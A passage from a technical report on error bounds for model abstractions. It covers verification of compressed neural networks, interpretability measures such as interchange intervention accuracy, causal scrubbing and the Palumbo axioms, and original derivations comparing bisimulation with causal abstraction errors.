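where eᵤ is the error of unit u and Sᵤ is the most that the rest of the network can magnify it. The formula still overestimates the error, because it uses each curve's steepest slope over its whole range and ignores cancellation between positive and negative errors.

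Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number of segments and divide them among the units to minimize this sum. Suppose two units have weights S of 10 and 1, and a unit with m segments has an error of 1/m². Giving each unit five segments makes the bound 0.44. Giving seven to the first and three to the second reduces it to 0.32.

On 13 networks, they compared this method with giving every unit five segments, measuring the width of the proven output range for inputs within 0.01 of zero. With this method, the range was narrower for ten networks, wider for two and the same for one, which had a single unit. For a weather forecasting network, the width fell from 0.715 to 0.511. For a network that predicts knee angles from a prosthetic's sensors, it rose from 0.748 to 0.792, so minimizing the error formula does not always minimize the final range.

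The ranges can also be far too wide. One network learned to multiply two numbers. If both numbers are within 0.01 of zero, their product is within 0.0001 of zero, but both methods gave a proven range more than 0.9 wide. Unless the network learned multiplication badly, almost all of that width is overestimation. Schwartz and colleagues also measured each unit's error at 1,000 points and left out their own correction for the gaps between those points. They judged the correction negligible, but the guarantee strictly requires it.

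### Sizes of network

The table lists the largest networks on which these methods produced results. The parameter counts in the first two rows follow from the layer sizes.

| Work | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chau and colleagues | three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, about 20 million parameters | accuracy on test images |
| Xiang and Shao | six hidden layers of 50 neurons, about 13,000 parameters | proven error for a region of inputs |
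| Schwartz and colleagues | about 22,000 parameters | proven range of outputs |

Prabhakar's paper contains no experiments. Schwartz and colleagues also tried a network with about 53,000 parameters, but the calculations exceeded their 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of segments. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li also describe existing methods as often unable to scale, and propose a probabilistic certificate for compressed networks instead. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than the networks for which these methods have proved bounds.

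## Errors in explanations of a network's internal computation, 2021 to 2026

The layer-by-layer bounds in the previous section compare only the outputs of two networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how a network arrives at its outputs. Each explanation they propose pairs a simple algorithm with a description of where the network stores the algorithm's variables. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so testing an explanation means examining the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

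### Swapping internal values between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied causal abstraction to trained networks. It treats the network as a detailed causal model and the explanation as a simpler one, then tests whether the explanation is a constructive abstraction of the network, as Beckers and Halpern define the term.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. One explanation is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), then repeating the base run with the source run's values copied in at that location. If the explanation is right, the output is now 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test needs no explicit abstraction map, because the source input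 determines which value to force in both the network and the model that explains it.

Geiger and colleagues then tested BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples that the network labeled correctly and tried swaps on all million ordered pairs. For each variable of the explanation, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. The explanation is guaranteed to hold only for swaps between members of such a set. The sets were much larger for BERT, which solved 88 percent of the test problems, than for an older kind of network that solved 46 percent.

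Later work mostly uses an average instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output:

accuracy = (pairs of base and source with matching outputs) / (all pairs of base and source)

If the explanation has one intermediate variable and the accuracy over all pairs is 1, the abstraction is exact. Researchers usually can't try every pair, so they estimate the accuracy from a random sample. Geiger and colleagues argue that higher accuracy gives researchers more justification for reasoning about the explanation instead of the network. However, like many measures of causal error since 2019, the accuracy is an average over both contexts (the base inputs) and interventions (the source inputs).

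### What the average leaves open

The same paper gives an example of how much an average can leave out. A network has two inputs and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its first neuron's value is 0.45 if the first input is true, plus 0.05 if the second is. Its second neuron's value is 0.05 if the first input is true, plus 0.5 if the second is. The network answers "true" when the two values sum to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four input combinations.

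The explanation is that each neuron stores one input and the output combines them. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the first neuron's value comes from the source input (true, false). Under this explanation, the output should be "true", but the neurons add up to only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each neuron) fail this way, so the accuracy is 81.25 percent.

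All six failures are among the eight swaps for which the explanation predicts "true". In the other two, the base and source inputs are identical, so the swap changes nothing. Accuracy on these eight swaps alone is 25 percent, and the error on any one of the six failing swaps is 1.

In general, if a new way of choosing swaps makes no swap more than C times as likely as before, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of C. Choosing only among the eight swaps makes each of them four times as likely, and the failure rate rises from 0.1875 to 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75, so the bound is exact here. But C can be very large when there are many possible swaps.

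*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured this effect on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. A simplified version kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and used them to approximate the rest. Each test swapped each of the 256 values with probability p, made the corresponding swaps in the original network, and compared the two predicted digits. The predictions agreed 98.4 percent of the time with p = 0.1, but only 55.9 percent of the time with p = 0.5.

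The first figure gives no useful bound on the second. A typical test swaps about 26 values when p is 0.1 and 128 when p is 0.5. Any particular choice of 128 values to swap is more than 10⁵⁶ times as likely when p is 0.5 as when p is 0.1.

Asiaee also provides confidence intervals that remain valid if an experimenter checks the results repeatedly and stops early. With p = 0.1, 93 swaps were enough to establish that the simplified network was at least 90 percent accurate. These intervals address sampling error for one chosen distribution of swaps. Asiaee notes that they do not establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure. They also don't bound the worst case. Even if 1,000 random swaps all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

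An explanation can also fail systematically on certain pairs of inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They tested whether one location stores the final answer and found an accuracy of about 0.78. The explanation worked well for swaps between inputs that share the same value of "A and B", but poorly for swaps between inputs where that value differs.

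One would expect this if the location stores only C. The answer equals C when "A and B" is false and is always "true" otherwise. Swaps between the groups make up 3/8 of all swaps, and half of them would fail, giving an accuracy of 13/16, or 0.81. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so a researcher can tell when to rely on the explanation.

Averaging also makes failure rates harder to combine across levels of explanation. If one explanation simplifies another, and both comparisons use the same swaps, the simpler explanation's failure rate in the network is at most the sum of the two measured rates. This bound may not hold if the swaps differ. Suppose the detailed explanation has ten variables and fails on 5 percent of swaps overall, but all the failures involve one variable, for which half the swaps fail. A simpler explanation that keeps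 only this variable can match the detailed one perfectly and still fail on half of its swaps in the network, even though the two measured rates sum to only 5 percent.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test that intervenes only on the network. An explanation implies that some internal values are interchangeable. For example, if a neuron encodes only whether a sentence is a question, replacing its value for one question with its value for another should not change the network's behavior. Causal scrubbing randomly swaps values that should be interchangeable under the explanation, then checks whether the network still behaves as before.

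The usual check of an explanation compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a network correctly adds or subtracts 1 degree depending on the wind, but its temperature forecasts are always 2 degrees too high. A wrong explanation is that the network ignores the wind. Replacing the wind's value with one from another day reduces some errors to 0 and raises the same number to 4, so the average error is still 2 and the wrong explanation passes. Comparing each day's forecast before and after the replacement would expose the mistake.

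An explanation can also pass because it is not specific enough. If every detail of the input counts as important at every step, the explanation allows no replacements, so the network's behavior cannot change.

### Four axioms

Interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing both compare final outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also compares intermediate steps. It divides the network into a sequence of components and the explanation into the same number of steps. After each component i, an abstraction map αᵢ turns the network's values into the explanation's symbols, and a map γᵢ turns symbols back into network values.

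Their four axioms each require a match with probability at least 1 − ε when inputs come from a given distribution.

| Axiom | Steps the explanation carries out | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | all steps up to i | the symbols after step i |
| Component equivalence | step i only | the symbols after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | all steps up to i | the final output |
| Component replaceability | step i only | the final output |

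In the component axioms, the network runs up to component i − 1, αᵢ₋₁ translates the result into symbols, and the explanation carries out step i on them. In the replaceability axioms, γᵢ then translates the result of step i back, and the network runs the remaining components. Each axiom must hold for every i. An experimenter can estimate ε by counting mismatches on test inputs, and Palumbo and colleagues always report the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

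### From component errors to a prefix error

Let Tᵢ be the network's first i components, and let hᵢ be step i of the explanation. Component equivalence holds for an input x if

αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))

Suppose this holds for x at every step up to i. The explanation's first step then gives the same symbols as the network's first component. Its second step therefore starts from the right symbols, so it gives the right result too, and so on up to step i. The prefix can be wrong only if at least one component check fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

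prefix error after step i ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εᵢ

Palumbo and colleagues derive the same bound for components with equal error ε, where it becomes iε for the first i components. The bound gives no information once i reaches 1/ε, because no probability exceeds 1. With an error of 1 percent per component, this happens at 100 components. If the failures at different steps are independent, the prefix error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁱ, the same formula as for ε-bisimulation.

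These errors add because the axioms require symbols to match exactly, so a step that starts from the right symbols has no earlier error to magnify. Worst-case errors in a network's layers, by contrast, can multiply. Requiring an exact match also means that a nearly correct symbol counts as completely wrong. The sum is an average over the chosen inputs, so it does not limit the error on any particular kind of input.

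Under the replaceability axioms, the errors of the components do not in general bound the error of the whole explanation. For example, suppose a network first computes the number 1 and then reports that it is positive. The explanation's first step gives 2, and its second step labels 1 as positive but 2 as negative. Replacing only the first component gives 2, which the network still reports as positive, and replacing only the second also gives "positive". Both component errors are therefore 0, but the whole explanation answers "negative". Palumbo and colleagues derive a bound only for networks in which every component is invertible and each γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ. The second component here is not invertible, because it gives the same answer for 1 and 2.

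### A transformer that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a transformer with two blocks of layers, which they trained to solve 2-SAT. Each 2-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The training set had 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, and the trained network answered correctly on 99.76 percent of test formulas.

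The explanation has three steps. The first block parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. With five variables there are only 32 assignments, so the network can check them all.

Two ways of describing the neurons were compared. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments, and the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complex one uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. For example, neuron 36 is active if the formula holds when only x₀ and x₁ are true, unless it also holds when only x₁ and x₃ are true.

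| Comparison | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses after step 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Output if the explanation does step 1 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Neuron states after step 2 | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Output if the explanation does steps 1 and 2 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Output of step 3, given the network's neuron states | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Output of the whole explanation | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

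The figure for step 1 means there was no mismatch on the test formulas when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. It would be 0.849 if the order counted. The whole explanation matches the output better than step 1 alone because the maps differ. When the explanation does only step 1, γ₁ has to turn clauses back into network values, which loses details that the second block uses.

### Better outputs from a worse account of the neurons

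The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately than the decision trees (an error of 0.309 against 0.182) but match the network's output better (0.0029 against 0.0128).

This is possible because the neuron state counts as wrong if any of 34 neurons is wrong, while the answer is "satisfiable" if at least one neuron is active. Most mistakes about the neurons therefore don't change the output.

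The exceptions in the decision trees explain why they do worse. Neuron 150 has the same rule as neuron 36 with the two assignments exchanged. If a formula has exactly these two assignments as solutions, each neuron's exception applies and both are inactive. No other neuron's decision tree covers either solution, so the explanation wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable" for every such formula, although its average output error is only about 1 percent.

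Each of the 32 assignments appears in at least one neuron's simple list, so the explanation answers every formula correctly. It disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, and the output error of 0.0029 is close to the network's own error rate of 0.0024. Any other correct method for solving 2-SAT would match the network's outputs equally well, even if it worked completely differently. The low output error is therefore weak evidence that the lists describe how the network works.

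The sum of component errors also ranks the two versions in the wrong order. It is smaller for the decision trees, although they predict the output less well than the simple lists. The sum is about 0.186 for the decision trees, nearly 15 times their output error of 0.0128, and about 0.313 for the simple lists, more than 100 times their output error.

The output error also depends on γ₂. The abstraction map α₂ counts a neuron as active when its value exceeds 0.5, but γ₂ gives every active neuron the value 2. In the real network, several moderately active neurons often combine to produce the answer "satisfiable", so one neuron at 0.5 may not be enough. Without the larger value, the output error rises to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the simple lists when the explanation replaces steps 1 and 2 of the network.

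### Leaving out the prefix axioms

To see what the component axioms miss, Palumbo and colleagues also damaged the explanation's first step by giving each clause a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. A formula has ten clauses, so about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, of formulas are affected. The table gives the results with decision trees.

| Error | Original explanation | Damaged explanation |
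|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence, step 1 | 0.00004 | 0.094 |
| Component equivalence, step 2 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Component equivalence, step 3 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Prefix equivalence, step 2 | 0.182 | 0.212 |
| Prefix equivalence, step 3 (whole explanation) | 0.0128 | 0.0315 |

The component errors for steps 2 and 3 do not change, because those checks start from the network's own states. The component check for step 1 detects the damage but does not measure how much of it reaches the output. The component errors now add up to 0.28, while the actual output error is 0.0315.

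Component errors help show which step is wrong, and their sum is a valid upper bound. But when a network is small enough to test the whole explanation directly, the prefix error is a far more accurate measure on the same inputs.

### Modular addition and the choice of rounding

The axioms need symbols that can be exactly equal, which is a problem when an explanation uses continuous numbers. Palumbo and colleagues encountered this with a network from earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to Nanda's team, the network works in three steps:

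1. It represents each number a by the sines and cosines of wa for five frequencies w.
2. It uses trigonometric identities to find the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. It chooses the answer c for which the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies is largest.

Without rounding, the equivalence errors for the first two steps were 1, because the calculated and actual values were never exactly equal. Palumbo and colleagues therefore rounded the first step's values to three decimal places. For the second step, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answers of both the network and the explanation. The error was then 0.0003, which corresponds to no mismatches on the test data.

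The second step's result depends entirely on this definition. When they instead rounded the step's values to one decimal place, the error was again 1. Their definition ignores differences that never affect the answer, but it also makes the check of internal values depend on outputs. They acknowledge that this dependence limits what the equivalence axioms can establish about the network's internal behavior.

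Measuring a distance between the values would avoid rounding, but the errors could then multiply, as they do in a network's layers.

### Explanations with the same outputs

A common objection to output-based tests is that they cannot distinguish between explanations that always give the same outputs but work differently inside. Palumbo and colleagues discuss an example in which a network stores 1/x where the explanation has x, and x is always positive. Each value determines the other, so copying the stored value from another input has the same effect in the network and the explanation. The wrong explanation therefore gets a perfect score on both interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing.

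The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an explanation that attributes an output to the wrong cause can be right on every tested input and still mispredict the network's behavior on new ones. For example, if every heavy box in the test data is red and every light box is blue, "the network detects red" and "the network detects weight" predict the same outputs on that data but different outputs for a heavy blue box.

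More detailed explanations reduce the problem. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* considers a network that sorts a list. If the explanation is a single step, "sort the list", causal scrubbing can't show which sorting method the network uses. If it instead gives the steps of one method and the network uses another, causal scrubbing would reject the explanation.

Palumbo and colleagues reply to the objection by restricting the maps between network values and symbols. If the maps must be linear, none can turn 1/x into x for more than two values of x, because a straight line meets the curve of 1/x at most twice. The wrong explanation then fails prefix equivalence. If the maps can be any function, they can compute 1/x themselves, and the two explanations again get the same score. They add that an analyst who wants the explanation to contain the computation would reject maps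 that perform it instead.

This is only a partial answer, because someone must still choose which maps to allow. A linear map may miss a variable that the network uses but stores nonlinearly. The 2-SAT study uses two nonlinear abstraction maps. One picks the clause whose typical representation is most similar to the network's values, and the other checks whether each neuron exceeds a threshold.

Errors are also harder to detect when a network computes the same thing twice. Suppose two parts of a network produce the same result, and later layers need only one of them. An explanation can be wrong about both parts, yet replacing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so detecting the mistake requires replacing both at once. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that covers every combination of replacements, but they have no efficient way to check it, and 30 parts already have more than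 a billion combinations.

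## The two kinds of error compared on the same systems

Verification and causal modelling both compare two routes to a prediction, one that abstracts first and one that abstracts last. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) defines a state abstraction as exact when the two routes agree. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) requires the same agreement for the results of interventions.

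*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses bisimulation metrics and causal abstraction as separate lines of related work. There appears to be no published comparison of the errors that arise when the two routes only nearly agree. The four derivations in this section are therefore original to this report, except for steps credited to a source.

### One step from every detailed state

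This reference's first derivation shows that the worst-case one-step causal error is the tolerance of an ε-bisimulation. Let f be an abstraction map from the states of a detailed Markov chain to those of a simple one, and let every state s have the same label as f(s). From s, we can take a step in the detailed chain and then apply f, or apply f and then take a step in the simple chain. If the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is at most ε for every s, then the relation pairing each s with f(s) is an ε-bisimulation.

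Let P give the probabilities of the detailed chain and Q those of the simple one. For a set Z of simple states, let f⁻¹(Z) be the set of detailed states that f maps into Z. The assumption is then that, for every s and Z,

|P(s, f⁻¹(Z)) − Q(f(s), Z)| ≤ ε

Let R pair each detailed state s with f(s), in both directions, and each state with itself. If the detailed chain can move from s into a set X, the simple chain must be able to match this by moving into f(X), the set of simple states that correspond to members of X. It can, because

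P(s, X) ≤ P(s, f⁻¹(f(X))) ≤ Q(f(s), f(X)) + ε

If the simple chain can move from f(s) into a set Z, the detailed chain must match this by moving into f⁻¹(Z), and the assumption gives

Q(f(s), Z) ≤ P(s, f⁻¹(Z)) + ε

Every state matches itself, so R is an ε-bisimulation. Conversely, if R is an ε-bisimulation, the last inequality holds for every Z, so the total variation is at most ε. The largest one-step error over all detailed states is therefore the smallest ε for which R is an ε-bisimulation.

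This is a causal abstraction error for experiments that set the whole detailed state at one moment and observe the abstract state one step later. The error is the worst case over all detailed states, including those that are identical in the simple model.

The closest published result is a theorem by Bian and Abate. It assumes that any two states in a group have similar probabilities of moving into each set of groups, and it gives the merged state the probabilities of one representative. The derivation above allows the merged state to have any probabilities, which can halve the tolerance. If a group contains two states that fail with probabilities 0 and 0.02, using either as the representative gives a tolerance of 0.02, while giving the merged state a failure probability of 0.01 reduces the tolerance to 0.01.

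An abstraction map also avoids a weakness of ε-bisimulation in general. Spork and colleagues showed that two chains can be ε-bisimilar even though no small correction makes them exactly bisimilar. With an abstraction map, a small correction always exists if at least one detailed state maps to every simple state. Moving at most ε of each detailed state's probability between groups makes the two routes agree exactly. The two chains are then 2ε-perturbed bisimilar, because that definition counts both the decreases and the increases.

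### Why these errors add along steps

The finite-horizon bound for ε-bisimulation, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, now applies to the abstraction. A direct argument for the slightly weaker bound kε shows why the error must be small from every detailed state.

A k-step run can follow the detailed chain for j steps, apply the abstraction f, and then follow the simple chain for the remaining k − j steps. Lowering j from k to 0, one step at a time, moves f from the end of the run to the beginning. Each change alters the result by at most ε, because the one-step error is at most ε from any state the detailed chain has reached, and the later steps of the simple chain cannot increase total variation. Together, the k changes alter the result by at most kε. The proof that causal errors add across levels also replaces one part at a time.

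If ε is 0, the grouping is strongly lumpable. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's classical theorem that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution exactly when the grouping is strongly lumpable. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that when a grouping is not strongly lumpable, at least two detailed states in the same group have different probabilities of moving to the other groups, so no single simple chain can be right for both. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that most groupings break the Markov property, so an approximate condition is usually the best available.

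### What averaging over implementations hides

Many causal measures average over the detailed ways of carrying out a simple intervention instead of checking every detailed state. This reference's second derivation shows that the errors of single mechanisms then fail to bound the error of the whole chain. The 2023 counterexample by Zennaro and colleagues depends on a direct effect that skips a variable, but the following example has no such effect.

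In the detailed model, X₁ is the type of fuse ordered for a machine, a or b. X₂ is the type the storeroom supplies, which is always b because type a is out of stock. X₃ is 1 if the machine runs, which it does exactly when the supplied fuse is type b. The simple model doesn't distinguish fuse types, so its first two variables have a single value, "a fuse". Its third variable is a fair coin toss. To force "a fuse" in the detailed model, an experimenter picks type a or b with equal probability.

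Testing each mechanism separately reveals no error. If we force the order, the storeroom supplies "a fuse" in both models. If we force the supply of a fuse, the machine runs half the time in both models, because a randomly chosen fuse is type b half the time. But when somebody orders a fuse and the storeroom supplies it, the machine always runs, while the simple model still gives a probability of ½.

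| Variables forced | Machine runs, detailed model | Machine runs, simple model | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supplied fuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Order and supplied fuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With ten such machines, the simple model gives a probability of 1/1,024 that all ten run. All ten always run, so the error is 0.999, although every mechanism still passes its own test.

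The error that Rischel and Weichwald define takes the maximum over all sets of variables, including the empty set, so it detects the problem. The error is 0.56 in the one-machine example, the Jensen–Shannon distance that corresponds to a total variation of 0.5. But a chain of 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ such sets, whereas checking single mechanisms from every detailed state requires only 99 tests after the first variable, each covering all the states of one variable.

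Zennaro and colleagues' short list pairs each variable with its direct causes. Their measure ISIL misses the problem with this list because it also spreads interventions evenly over the detailed values. Their measure IC detects the problem with the same list because it forces type a and type b separately. The machine never runs with type a and always runs with type b, so the coin toss is off by 0.5 in either case. The supply mechanism has no error, so the two errors sum to 0.5, which is exactly the error of the whole chain.

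An averaged error can still give a valid bound if one also measures how much the detailed states in each group differ. Let e be the largest averaged one-step error, and let δ be the largest total variation between the abstracted next-step distributions of two detailed states in the same group. The average for a group is within δ of the distribution for each of its members, so the one-step error from any detailed state is at most e + δ. The error after k steps is then at most k(e + δ), by the first derivation. If the grouping is strongly lumpable, δ is 0 and the averaged error alone gives the bound, ke. For the fuses, e is 0 but δ is 1, so the bound is k.

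The causal abstraction error in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compares the models for each detailed intervention before it averages. It would therefore detect an error of 0.5 in the last mechanism of the fuse example. It also includes a test that intervenes on the variables the simple model leaves out, to confirm that they have no effect. The paper tried more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, and only causal measures that included this test reliably separated valid explanations from deliberately broken ones. A check from every detailed state includes this test automatically, because the omitted variables are part of the state.

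### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance over 100 steps

This reference's third derivation is about the choice of distance. It again uses components A and B, modeled as causal chains with one variable per step, where B fails with probability 0.01 at each step. To allow every intervention, A again has a "failed" state, which it enters only if an intervention forces it to and then never leaves.

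| Measure | One step | 100 steps | Sum of 100 one-step values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.634 | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.071 | 0.654 | 7.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.0050 | 0.427 | 0.50 |

The 100-step values apply to both the final state and the complete record. Only B can produce a record of a failure, so the time of the failure gives no further information about which component produced the record.

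After 100 steps, the Jensen–Shannon distance and the total variation are almost equal. For one step, however, the Jensen–Shannon distance is seven times the total variation. Adding up this one-step distance over 100 steps gives 7.08, although the Jensen–Shannon distance cannot exceed 1.

**The factor of 1.18.** A Jensen–Shannon distance always limits total variation. Let m be the even mixture of two distributions p and q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from p to m and from q to m. Since m lies halfway between them, its total variation from each is ½TV, where TV is the total variation between p and q. By Pinsker's inequality, each of the two divergences is at least 2(½TV)² = ½TV² in natural logarithms, so their average is too. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

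(Jensen–Shannon distance)² ≥ TV² / (2 ln 2)

TV ≤ √(2 ln 2) × Jensen–Shannon distance ≈ 1.18 × Jensen–Shannon distance

No smaller factor works for all distributions. For a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.501, the total variation is 0.001 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.00085, so the ratio is 1.18.

Total variation also bounds the Jensen–Shannon distance from above. Two distributions with total variation TV share a common part of weight 1 − TV. A sample from the common part carries no information about its source, and any other sample carries at most one bit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore at most TV, and the distance, which is its square root, is at most √TV. If either distance is small, so is the other, but a total variation of 0.01 allows a Jensen–Shannon distance of up to 0.1.

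Adding Jensen–Shannon distances over time steps gives a bound that gets looser as the steps get shorter. If an outcome that is impossible in one model has a small probability δ in the other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about δ/2, and the distance, which is its square root, is about √(δ/2). Suppose an engineer describes the same component with time steps one hundredth as long, each with about one hundredth of the failure probability. The sum of the total variations over the mission stays close to 1, but the sum of the Jensen–Shannon distances rises from about 7 to about 71.

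Adding the divergences and taking the square root at the end works much better. If j is the largest single-step divergence from any state, the divergence between complete records of k steps is at most 2kj.

To see why, recall the game in which a player sees a record and has to guess which model produced it. The information in the whole record is the sum of the new information from each step. By the time of a given step, the earlier part of the record may have made one model more likely than the other. If one model now has probability π, the new information is a concave function of π that is 0 when π is 0 or 1. Such a function can never exceed twice its value at π = ½, and that value is at most j. Each step therefore adds at most 2j. Taking the square root gives

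distance after k steps ≤ √(2k) × largest one-step distance

For A and B over 50 steps, this bound is 0.71. The true Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.48, and the sum of the one-step distances is 3.54. The argument also works when an abstraction map merges states, as long as the one-step limit holds from every detailed state.

**When information measures give the better bound.** For A and B, adding total variations is still the best of these methods if one wants to limit the probability of an event. Over 50 steps it gives 0.5, while the new bound gives 1.18 × 0.71, or 0.83. The order reverses for a model that estimates a fair coin's probability of heads as 0.501. The 0.001 tolerance on each toss gives a bound of 0.095 for 100 tosses. The bound from divergences is

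1.18 × √200 × 0.00085 ≈ 0.014

and the true total variation is about 0.008. The tolerance allows for all the errors to push in the same direction and never be hidden by chance. In reality, the ordinary variation in the number of heads largely conceals such a small bias. Total variation thus suits rare outcomes that one model rules out, such as B's failures, and information measures suit small errors in the probabilities of common outcomes.

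Kullback–Leibler divergence gives an even tighter bound for the coin. It adds along steps without the factor of 2, and applying Pinsker's inequality to the total gives 0.010. Rischel and Weichwald rejected this measure because it does not compose across levels, but an engineer who simplifies a model only once and then runs it for many steps can reasonably use it.

### Interventions inside the system

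A labelled Markov chain describes a system that nobody intervenes on, so bisimulation can merge states that respond very differently to an intervention. This reference's fourth derivation concerns this gap on the verification side.

Suppose two hospitals run on mains power, one with a working backup generator and one with a broken one, and an observer sees only whether the lights are on. If the mains never fails, the lights stay on forever in both hospitals, so they are bisimilar and their bisimilarity distance is 0. But if somebody cuts the mains, the lights stay on in the first hospital and go out in the second.

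One can close the gap by adding each intervention to the model as an action. Markov decision processes already have actions, and *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the usual definition of bisimulation for them, which compares transition probabilities separately for each action. With "cut the mains" as an action, the two hospitals are at distance 1. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* draws the same conclusion for grouped states, that both the ordinary dynamics and the dynamics under each relevant intervention must depend only on the group.

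The first derivation carries over directly. Let Pₐ and Qₐ be the probabilities of the next state when somebody carries out intervention a, and let "do nothing" be one of the interventions. The condition becomes

|Pₐ(s, f⁻¹(Z)) − Qₐ(f(s), Z)| ≤ ε for every s, every Z and every a

Bian and Abate note that their results extend in this way to models with actions. The bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ then holds for any sequence of interventions, even if the experimenter chooses each one after seeing the labels so far. As long as two linked copies remain in paired states, they show the same labels, so the experimenter applies the same intervention to both.

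Repairing the component at step 50 puts both A and B in the "working" state with certainty, so that step has no error, and the difference over 100 steps falls slightly, from 0.634 to 1 − 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.630.

In causal abstraction, the simple model usually has its own interventions, and several detailed interventions can correspond to one of them, as many wind maps correspond to "westerly". One can allow for this by replacing Qₐ with the probabilities under the simple intervention that corresponds to a. The proof is unchanged, but every detailed version of a simple intervention must satisfy the condition. This kind of abstraction changes the actions as well as the states, and Zhang and colleagues discuss it separately from their main definition.

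Treating interventions as actions makes the model larger. If the state has ten yes-or-no variables, and an experimenter can leave each one alone or force it to either value, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 actions. Allowing only single-variable interventions would reduce the number, but Beckers and colleagues advise against it because some differences appear only under joint interventions, as in the staircase light example. In practice, one has to choose a set of interventions, and the guarantee covers only those.

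Actions also help with composition in context, since a part receives its inputs from the rest of the system in the same way as it would from an experimenter. Suppose a machine contains m copies of a part, each with its own independent randomness, and the rest of the machine responds only to their labels. If the condition holds for every input, then replacing all m copies changes the probability of any event within k steps by at most

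1 − (1 − ε)ᵐᵏ

For five copies of B over ten steps, the bound is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, which is exactly the probability that at least one copy fails.

### The main measures side by side

In the table, "no general bound" means that small errors in the parts do not by themselves guarantee a small error in the whole. The worst-case causal error follows the same recursion as the layers of a neural network if the experimenter can set the whole state at each step.

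| Measure | Across levels | Along steps | In context | Behavior it bounds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimilarity distance, undiscounted | Adds | Built into the definition | Grows with the number of uses; no bound for endless repetition | Every event, over a run of any length | Exact probabilities, since small errors can make it jump |
| Bisimilarity distance, discounted | Adds | Built into the definition | Bounded even for endless repetition | Discounted reward (in the version with rewards) and early events | Must not discount the future more heavily than the task does |
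| ε-bisimulation, or the largest one-step abstraction error | Adds | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐᵏ for m copies | Every event settled within k steps | Holds from every detailed state; covers only interventions included as actions |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | No general bound | Adds | Adds over independent copies | Every event, through Pinsker's inequality | Infinite if the simple model rules out something that can happen |
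| Worst-case causal error with a chosen outcome distance | Adds, after multiplying by stretch factors | Adds, after multiplying by stretch factors | No general bound | Scores that change no faster than the chosen distance | Covers only the allowed interventions |
| Jensen–Shannon causal error, maximum over all intervention sets | Adds | No general bound from single mechanisms | No general bound | Every event, to within 1.18 times the error | Holds for one fixed mixture of detailed implementations |
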